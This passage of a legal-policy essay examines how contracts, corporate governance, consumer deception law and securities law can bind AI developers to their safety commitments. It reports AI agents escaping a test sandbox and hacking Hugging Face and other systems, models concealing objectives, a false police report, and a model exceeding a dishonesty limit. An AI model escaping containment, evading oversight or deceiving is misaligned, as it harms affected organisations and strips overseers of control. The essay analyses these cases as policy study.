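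Making the remedy large enough is harder. In the game between two companies, a penalty works only if it exceeds what a company gains by dropping its promise. Contract law, however, aims to compensate the other party, and section 356 of the Restatement lets the parties set damages in advance only if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss. Suppose the supplier gains $500 million by releasing a model early and the hospital loses $300,000. A payment of $600 million would deter the release, but a court would almost certainly consider it a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

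An order forbidding the release would avoid this difficulty, because its effect on the supplier doesn't depend on how much the hospital has lost. But judges have discretion to refuse such orders, and they are often reluctant to supervise complicated work.

Lenders have more at stake and can agree on larger consequences. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". On the full amount, the extra four percentage points would cost about $1.7 billion a year. The agreement finances equipment, but a lender could similarly raise the interest rate if a company failed a safety test.

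### Choosing a counterparty

A contract binds a company only if the counterparty, the other party to it, wants to enforce it. The table compares five candidates.

| Counterparty | What it can bargain with | Why it might not enforce a safety promise |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Large purchases and access to public work | It may want fewer restrictions than the developer does |
| Business customer | Fees and the threat to leave | Its own loss is usually small, and it may want the new model |
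| Investor or lender | Money that it releases in stages | It may profit from the release it is supposed to prevent |
| Insurer | Cover and the price of cover | It can exclude a catastrophic risk instead of policing it |
| Evaluator | A certificate that the developer needs | It may depend on the developer for fees and access |

Investors already attach conditions to their money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. An investor could also tie funding to safety milestones, but a milestone that delayed a release would also delay the revenue that attracted the investor.

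An insurer has a more direct interest in preventing accidents, but only up to its policy limit. If a policy covers up to $1 billion and a catastrophe causes $500 billion of damage, the insurer bears 0.2% of the loss. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Customers may be able to get better terms than the hospital did. Suppliers commonly use contracts to limit their liability to customers, but Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes Anthropic's warning that such limits may not hold up. Even so, a customer's lawyers will mostly negotiate over harm to the customer, while the worst harms from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no contract with the supplier.

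Evaluators can establish the facts but lose little money from a breach, so they are better suited to verifying a promise than to suing over it. The most workable combination is probably a lender that can raise its interest rate without proving a loss and an evaluator paid by someone other than the developer. Governments have the most bargaining power, but the US government has recently used it to seek looser restrictions.

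### The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

Anthropic relied on terms in its contracts when it refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 26 February, a day before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic refused to accept such a term.

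The Pentagon could not rewrite the contract alone, so it used its power over purchasing. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had announced in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

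Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal district court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

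On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

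The exclusion also affects companies that sell to the Pentagon. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic warns investors that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

The contract worked in one respect, because the Pentagon could not remove the prohibitions without Anthropic's agreement. But Anthropic was the party that wanted them. If it had agreed to drop them, the people they protected would have had no contractual right to object. A safety contract therefore needs at least one party that will still want the restriction when keeping it becomes a burden, or an outside body that must consent to any change.

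### Public benefit corporations

A company can also try to bind itself through its legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance a stated public purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its first public sale of shares, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

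The public cannot enforce that duty. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Stockholders can sue over the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

Listing would make it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so 2% would be roughly 340 million. Each co-founder owns about 240 million of the shares that Anthropic plans to list, which alone are less than 2%. Once the company is listed, a modest investment fund could sue.

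A lawsuit claiming that Anthropic's directors breached their balancing duty by withdrawing the promise to pause would probably fail. A director satisfies that duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A judge could find that a sensible director might accept Anthropic's collective action argument as a reason for the withdrawal, even if the judge disagreed with the argument.

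Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses itself against five goals it chose, such as making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". The report ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

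For a company to give up public benefit status, its board must propose a charter amendment and its stockholders must approve it. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes, but since 2020 a majority has been enough unless the charter requires more.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors without going to court. It holds a single special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The share has no financial value and normally carries no other votes. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so they do not gain when its share price rises.

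*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy, but *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the Trust can stop company decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The Trust could then presumably act through the directors it elects, which may reconcile the two accounts.

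Those directors could block a weaker safety policy because the board must approve every revision, but only if the Trust fills its seats. According to loops, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant on 7 October 2026. The three directors not chosen by the Trust were the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both co-founders, and one director elected by investors. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a revision that month and the others had supported it, the vote would have been tied. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could then have broken the tie in favour of the revision. Under the policy, he would also have helped to propose it.

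The trustees' judgement matters as much as their powers. Lichtenberg lists the four serving in October as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without a technical background could take expert advice, but they would still have to decide whom to believe when Anthropic's experts called a revision safe.

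Just before its public offering is complete, Anthropic will also issue one Class F share to a company owned by seven of its co-founders. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. If the founders vote together, they can outvote everyone else combined on these matters.

Any four of the seven founders can direct that vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of the founders can agree, the share's votes will divide in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders, so a 60–40 split among the public would decide the matter. Selling more shares to the public won't dilute the founders' vote, but the Class F share will disappear if fewer than three of the seven remain in the company for 90 days.

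The founders' 50.1% would give them the stockholder majority needed to end Anthropic's public benefit status, unless the charter requires a larger one. But the board would first have to propose the change, and the Trust elects most of the board, so the founders and the Trust can check each other here.

The Trust is well protected against investors who want faster profits, because public shareholders could not remove it against the founders' wishes. It is less secure against the founders and employees, who also feel pressure to keep up with rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing these two groups, acting together, to overrule the Trust. Anthropic will issue employees a separate class of shares with votes on certain limited matters, and employees who leave for a competitor will lose those shares.

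However, employees might be more cautious than the founders. Many employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 statement about the pressure not to slow down, and some Anthropic employees joined the company because of its safety promises. If they refused to help the founders overrule the Trust, the Trust would keep its majority.

Some version of this override existed by 2023, when the lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. They also wrote that Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. In October 2026, loops was still urging Anthropic to publish that agreement. Anthropic filed it with the prospectus later that month, so outsiders can now check what the Trust may do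 and who may override it. The company also has a legal reason to describe these arrangements accurately, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI is bound in a different way because it began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of Delaware and California investigated when OpenAI set out to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. In October 2025, Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Both relied on commitments from OpenAI.

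OpenAI promised that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control by appointing the directors of the new corporation. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of directors of a public benefit corporation, who may weigh safety against profit.

The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own rules would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's. If OpenAI weakened its Preparedness Framework, the committee could still stop a release. The undertakings do not prevent OpenAI from rewriting the framework, nor do they set capability thresholds, so the protection depends largely on whether the committee is willing to use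 its power.

That willingness depends partly on the Foundation, whose board oversees the committee. When OpenAI gave the undertakings, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the corporation they were supposed to oversee. Even a conscientious director who had approved a launch on the corporation's board would have to be ready to question it on the Foundation's.

OpenAI cannot properly release itself from the undertakings, and it agreed to give notice of significant changes to its governance. But an attorney general can agree to new terms or decide not to act on a violation, and voters can elect a successor with different priorities. A customer or an OpenAI employee would have no obvious way to force the state to act.

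### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave $38 million to help start it as a nonprofit, went to court to try to enforce its founding promises. In his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024 and withdrawn that June, he alleged that OpenAI had breached a "Founding Agreement", which he pieced together from emails and the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. He sued again in federal court that August. At trial he argued that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by moving the organisation away from its nonprofit mission.

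On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously decided that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The claims had a three-year time limit, and the jury found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

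The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, so the case does not establish that companies may abandon such promises.

It does show how a time limit on lawsuits can protect a company that changes in stages. A challenger who sues at the first announcement may not yet be able to show harm, but if they wait for the harm, the time limit may have been running since the announcement. Companies also revise their safety frameworks in stages, so someone challenging the loss of a commitment might have to work out which of several versions started the time limit.

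Donors face another obstacle, because in American law the attorney general normally enforces a charity's purposes and a private person needs a special interest to sue. The state also has more time to sue, since California's Government Code gives the Attorney General up to ten years after a claim arises to enforce a charitable trust.

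## Suing a company for misleading safety statements

Deception law penalises a company that misleads people about what it does, even if nobody has a contract with it, but does not require it to promise anything about safety. A developer that publishes nothing about testing is therefore hard to hold liable under this law, while one that claims to test every model before release and then skips a model may be liable. Testing the model or withdrawing the claim is usually enough to avoid misleading future customers.

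### What a claimant must prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

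Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant and states that its staff watch every test of unreleased models around the clock, but nobody watches at weekends. The statement is false, but the FTC must also show that it could matter to someone choosing a coding assistant. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter, though the developer could try to prove that its customers cared only about price and speed.

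The FTC can also act against an unfair practice without pointing to any false statement. It must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Proving that a practice is "fraudulent" is much easier under the UCL than in an ordinary fraud case, because a claimant only has to show that the practice is likely to deceive members of the public.

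An AI company might reply that its safety framework is a contribution to public debate, not an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument when it was sued over press releases and letters to universities that defended the conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these statements were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to keep its customers. A safety framework fits that description fairly well, especially if the sales team sends it to customers.

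The two statutes differ most in who may use them.

| Claimant | What it must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, under section 5 | A material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers, or an unfair practice | An order to stop, and usually fines only if the company later breaks that order |
| California's Attorney General and some local public lawyers, under the UCL | A practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | An order to stop, money back for those who lost it, and up to $2,500 per violation |
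| Private person or organisation, under the UCL | The same, plus money or property lost because of the practice | An order to stop and money back, but no damages |

A customer can lose money in the legal sense even if the product works. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." could sue because they would not have bought the locks had they known they contained foreign parts. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot because of a false claim about safety testing could make the same argument. Few people would hire a lawyer over $20 a month, so in practice the suit would have to be a class action.

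People who never bought anything from the company have a harder time suing, although a catastrophe could harm them just as much. Marc Kasky sued Nike on behalf of the general public without claiming that he had lost anything. California voters ended that kind of lawsuit in 2004.

Advocacy groups may have a way around this. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let an organisation sue because it had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. On 12 November 2026, four groups brought a UCL case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent their systems from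 causing harm. They ask for a court order but no money.

Other states also have consumer protection laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits that attorneys general from Arizona to West Virginia filed against OpenAI in October. The attorneys general coordinated, shared the same lawyers and used long identical passages in their filings. The cases mostly concern harm to ChatGPT users, not catastrophic risk, but they show how quickly a company can face many state plaintiffs at once.

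### Practice, intention and aspiration

A claimant's chances depend heavily on the kind of statement the company made. Claims about present practice are the easiest to test. For example, Anthropic describes its security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed", and a court can check whether the reviews took place by asking for the reviewers' reports.

A statement of intention, such as OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold, is harder to challenge in court. When a company makes such a promise, the only fact it asserts is that it intends to keep it. If the company means the promise and publicly withdraws it before acting differently, it is difficult to identify when the company misled anyone.

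That changes if the company drops the plan in private and leaves the promise online. Suppose managers decide in March to stop testing for biological risks, but the promise to test stays on the company's website until June. Customers who sign up in April have read something that was no longer true. Similarly, a claimant suing over Anthropic's former promise to pause would need evidence that the company never meant it, or had given it up before it told the public in February 2026.

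Aspirational statements are the weakest basis for a claim. Courts dismiss claims based on "puffery", meaning statements so general that no reasonable person would rely on them, such as "Safety is at the heart of what we do". Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" a pause is only slightly firmer, because the company could consider a pause, decide against it, and still have kept its promise.

Companies often mix statements about what they do now with statements about what they aspire to do. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". This phrase covers both, so readers have to check the details to learn which commitments the company already keeps.

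A company can also break a promise without clearly deceiving anyone. xAI's coding model exceeded the dishonesty limit in the company's framework, but xAI published the result in the model card. A customer who had read only the framework would not have known this, and the FTC does not accept that a disclosure in one document automatically cures a misleading claim in another.

### Broken privacy promises

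Privacy policies are the best precedent for legal action over misleading safety statements. In the 1990s, most American websites had no legal duty to publish one, but many did so to reassure customers. In 1998, the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of sharing members' information after promising not to. GeoCities settled, and the FTC went on to bring many similar cases. It could act against a company for breaking a privacy promise even if the company had been free not to make one.

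The FTC applied the same reasoning to promises that companies broke by accident. In 2001, an employee of the drug maker Eli Lilly sent a message that revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders to take their medicine, many of them Prozac users. The FTC argued that Lilly's promises of confidentiality were misleading because the company had not trained and supervised its staff well enough to keep those promises. By that logic, a developer that describes its test environments as secure is also claiming to have taken reasonable steps to secure them.

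The main case on changing a policy involved Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses. It had told customers that it would not sell or rent their personal information without explicit consent, and would let them opt out if its practices changed. In 2003, it began renting out customers' details, including their children's ages and sex. Some weeks later it rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new text to people who had signed up under the old one.

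In 2004, the FTC made three separate charges against Gateway. It alleged that Gateway deceived customers by renting out their data while its policy still ruled this out, and deceived them again by not notifying them of the policy change as promised. It also alleged that Gateway acted unfairly by applying the new policy to data it had already collected. This third charge would have applied even if the new policy had been clear. Under the settlement, Gateway could not share the older data unless customers actively agreed, and it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

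That sum is too small to deter companies. The FTC relies instead on the larger penalties a company faces if it violates an earlier order. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after changes to its privacy settings exposed information users had chosen to keep private. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. An AI company's first misleading safety statement might cost it little in an FTC case, but the resulting order would make a second one expensive. Nearly all of these privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have rarely tested the FTC's theory about retroactive changes.

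### Old data and old models

The Gateway settlement protected only people who had already handed over their data and could not take it back, so the company remained free to write a weaker policy for future customers. This precedent can limit how AI companies revise their safety policies only if those policies contain something comparable to data that customers have already handed over.

Prepaid subscriptions come closest to supporting a claim. If a business pays for a year of access because of a developer's safety framework, and the developer weakens the framework after three months, the business has a decent argument that the developer should honour the old terms until the year is up or refund the remaining nine months. Refunds of that size would probably not change a developer's decision about a major release.

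A more ambitious argument concerns models that a company has already trained. Suppose a developer promises strong protection against theft for any model above a certain threshold, trains such a model, and then lowers the standard. A thief could still copy the model's weights. The developer created this danger while publicly promising to guard against it, and the public cannot undo the training, just as Gateway's customers could not retrieve their data.

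Under an old-model rule, a company could lower its standards for future models but not for existing ones. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic must have done most of the training by then, so the rule might have held Opus 4 to the earlier, wider standard.

The argument appears untested and has real weaknesses. Gateway's customers gave the company something in return for its promise, but most people a stolen model could harm have given the developer nothing. The FTC would also have to show that the change was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which is hard to do for an improbable catastrophe.

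Even if the argument about old models succeeded, it would not apply to the promise to pause, because that promise concerned models that Anthropic had not yet built. Dropping it affected only the future, and the privacy precedent allows changes of that kind.

The precedent may be more useful against silent revisions. A changelog or blog post is also a statement to the public, and one that lists the commitments a company has strengthened but omits those it has weakened may mislead even if every item is true. Zhu found many such omissions, but a claimant would have to show that customers cared about the missing items, many of which were technical.

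### *California v. OpenAI*

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a test environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI announced this on 21 July as an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

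California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance instead of Senate Bill 53, which has a narrower rule against false statements.

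The table shows the core of the deception claim in the California Attorney General's complaint. No court has ruled on the allegations in either column.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What Bonta alleges was true |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
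| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It deliberately left out or removed protections that its released models have, and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate |

Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, including foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI.

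Most of the statements in the table describe present practice, so this case is stronger than one about a broken promise to pause. "Constant oversight" is the hardest to defend. If OpenAI used words to that effect, it will struggle to explain why another company had to tell it about the attack. "Robust" is easier to defend, because a monitoring system can be robust and still fail. OpenAI could also argue that its customers were choosing a chatbot or a coding tool and did not care how the company ran its experiments.

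Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A breach would be relevant to a deception claim if OpenAI had told the public that it followed such policies. It is not deceptive in itself, because an internal policy cannot mislead people who have never read it. A breach could also help prove that OpenAI knew what careful testing required and chose not to do it.

The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself rather than OpenAI's statements, so OpenAI could not escape it by rewriting its policies. A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever created it to fix it. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld such an order against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous.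 They later settled for $305 million. Applying nuisance law to software tests is a stretch, and judges in other states have been wary of expanding it.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay people who lost money and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

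The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million customers who saw a misleading claim, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have accepted large counts before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 communications at $1,250 each.

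The lawsuit may matter as much for the information it produces as for its outcome. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also highlights the accusation of stonewalling. If the case survives OpenAI's first challenges, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can settle disputes over what the company may withhold.

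OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson said that since the incident the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It said it would keep working with Bonta's office, but objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

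The objection has some merit. The advocacy groups' complaint, filed four days earlier, also cites incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a shared technical problem is a poor defense against a deception claim. If every developer struggles to contain its agents, a developer that claimed to have them under constant oversight would look worse. The objection is a better argument for industry-wide rules.

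The case is at a very early stage. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI did not have to answer in court before mid-December.

### What changes when a developer sells shares

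Investors can sue for damages, which customers cannot do under the UCL. The main federal rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, bans misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares of private companies. An investor must show that the statement was false or misleading on a material point, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that the investor relied on it and lost money as a result.

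A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and facts about safety can easily qualify. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a safety failure could cost investors money, such as legal liability, tighter regulation, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Its analyst expects Anthropic to have more to say about safety than almost any other AI company because safety is central to its brand.

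Courts still dismiss claims based on a company's vague, optimistic statements. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its ethics code before its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over violations of it. Shareholders sued, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2017 because such codes are "inherently aspirational" and Hewlett-Packard had not claimed that everyone obeyed its code.

Massey Energy, a coal company, repeatedly told investors that safety came first and published an accident rate that compared well with the rest of the industry. In 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Investors sued, alleging that the accident figures were false. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it settled for $265 million. Investors had a specific number they could try to disprove, and Massey's constant emphasis on safety made it harder to argue that safety didn't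 matter to them.

An AI developer's general statement about responsible development is like Hewlett-Packard's code. But if the developer sells itself as the careful one and claims that outside experts tested every model, that claim is closer to Massey's accident rate.

Anthropic took on additional liability in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

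Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus. If it included a materially false statement, buyers of the shares it registered can sue Anthropic without proving that the company knew the statement was false, and generally without proving that they read it. The federal "safe harbour" for forecasts that come with proper warnings does not apply to an initial public offering.

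Investors' claims could be far larger than any consumer penalty. If the discovery of a false safety statement in the prospectus pushed the shares 10% below the offering price, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion in total. They could recover only losses caused by that statement, so Anthropic would argue that other news explained the fall.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic therefore had good reason to warn investors thoroughly. It devoted about 90 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

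The words "have been" matter legally because a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true, as the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Alphabet* (2021). In 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed data from its Google+ social network, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the risks it had already described had not materially changed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic would have invited the same claim if it had written only that its safeguards "may" fail.

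Other passages are more conditional. Anthropic warns of "a risk" that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". ABC News reports that before filing, Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked three organisations on their own during tests. A plaintiff might argue that the warning should have mentioned this. Anthropic could answer that three organisations are not "at scale", and that investors already knew about the hacks. Whether the warning was misleading would also depend on the rest of the prospectus.

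Nolan quotes Anthropic's admission that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". An investor who read that could hardly claim later that Anthropic had promised reliable measurements.

Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The website The State of AI describes the choice Anthropic faced before filing. Describing the danger as starkly as some of its own staff do would give plaintiffs' lawyers a useful concession, but understating it would contradict what Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, had already said in public. The article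 suggests that understating the danger might expose the company more.

Securities law also serves mainly to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote at length about risks to shareholders but said little about risks to everyone else, and argues for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Investors can recover money only if a misleading statement affected the share price. A near miss that never became public would cost them nothing, so they would have no claim.

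Listing its shares on a stock exchange does not oblige a company to keep its safety framework. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that mere silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. If Anthropic withdraws another commitment and describes the change accurately, shareholders who object can sell their shares but will find it hard to sue for deception.

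### The reward for vague promises

Companies are most exposed to liability for false statements when their statements are precise. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of expert testing for every model but does 180, while another says it takes testing seriously but does none. The first developer was more careful, but it made a false statement, while the second probably only engaged in puffery. A lawyer who has read Bonta's complaint would therefore advise AI companies to describe their oversight less precisely, for example by deleting the word "constant".

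A company's frank statements about risk can also be used against it. Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November and repeated its warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, the advocacy groups quoted that warning against it in their complaint.

Companies already retreat from precise commitments without being sued. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty after critics pointed out that the company had breached it, so embarrassment alone may be enough to make a company retreat. Lawsuits would add to that pressure.

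Vague language may not fully protect a company, because the FTC judges the overall impression the company creates. The FTC brought a case against Eli Lilly over a general assurance of confidentiality that contained no numbers. This standard helps the case against a company when its conduct falls far below what any reader would expect. It helps less when the company uses a word like "acceptable", because readers have no shared idea of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

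Companies also gain from being precise. A hospital choosing between suppliers will learn more from "200 hours" than from "seriously", and may pay more for the precise commitment. This works only if customers read safety documents and can tell good commitments from bad ones, and most customers probably can't.

A better reply is that a precise statement creates legal risk only if it's wrong. A developer that truthfully reports, after testing a model, that experts spent 180 hours on it has little to fear from deception law. Companies could respond to liability by promising less and reporting more, as Anthropic has begun to do with its Risk Reports. Outsiders would then learn more about what companies have done, but they would have fewer commitments about what companies will do, and those commitments are supposed to stop a dangerous model.

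Legislators could reduce the legal risk of making precise safety commitments, much as Congress did for business forecasts in 1995. A company that missed a specific commitment might avoid liability if it had made the commitment in good faith and disclosed the failure within, say, ten days. However, companies might then make impressive promises they had little chance of keeping and disclose each failure by the deadline. Legislators could instead specify what a safety framework must contain, so that a company could not avoid liability by writing a vaguer one.

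## Laws that make a company follow its own framework

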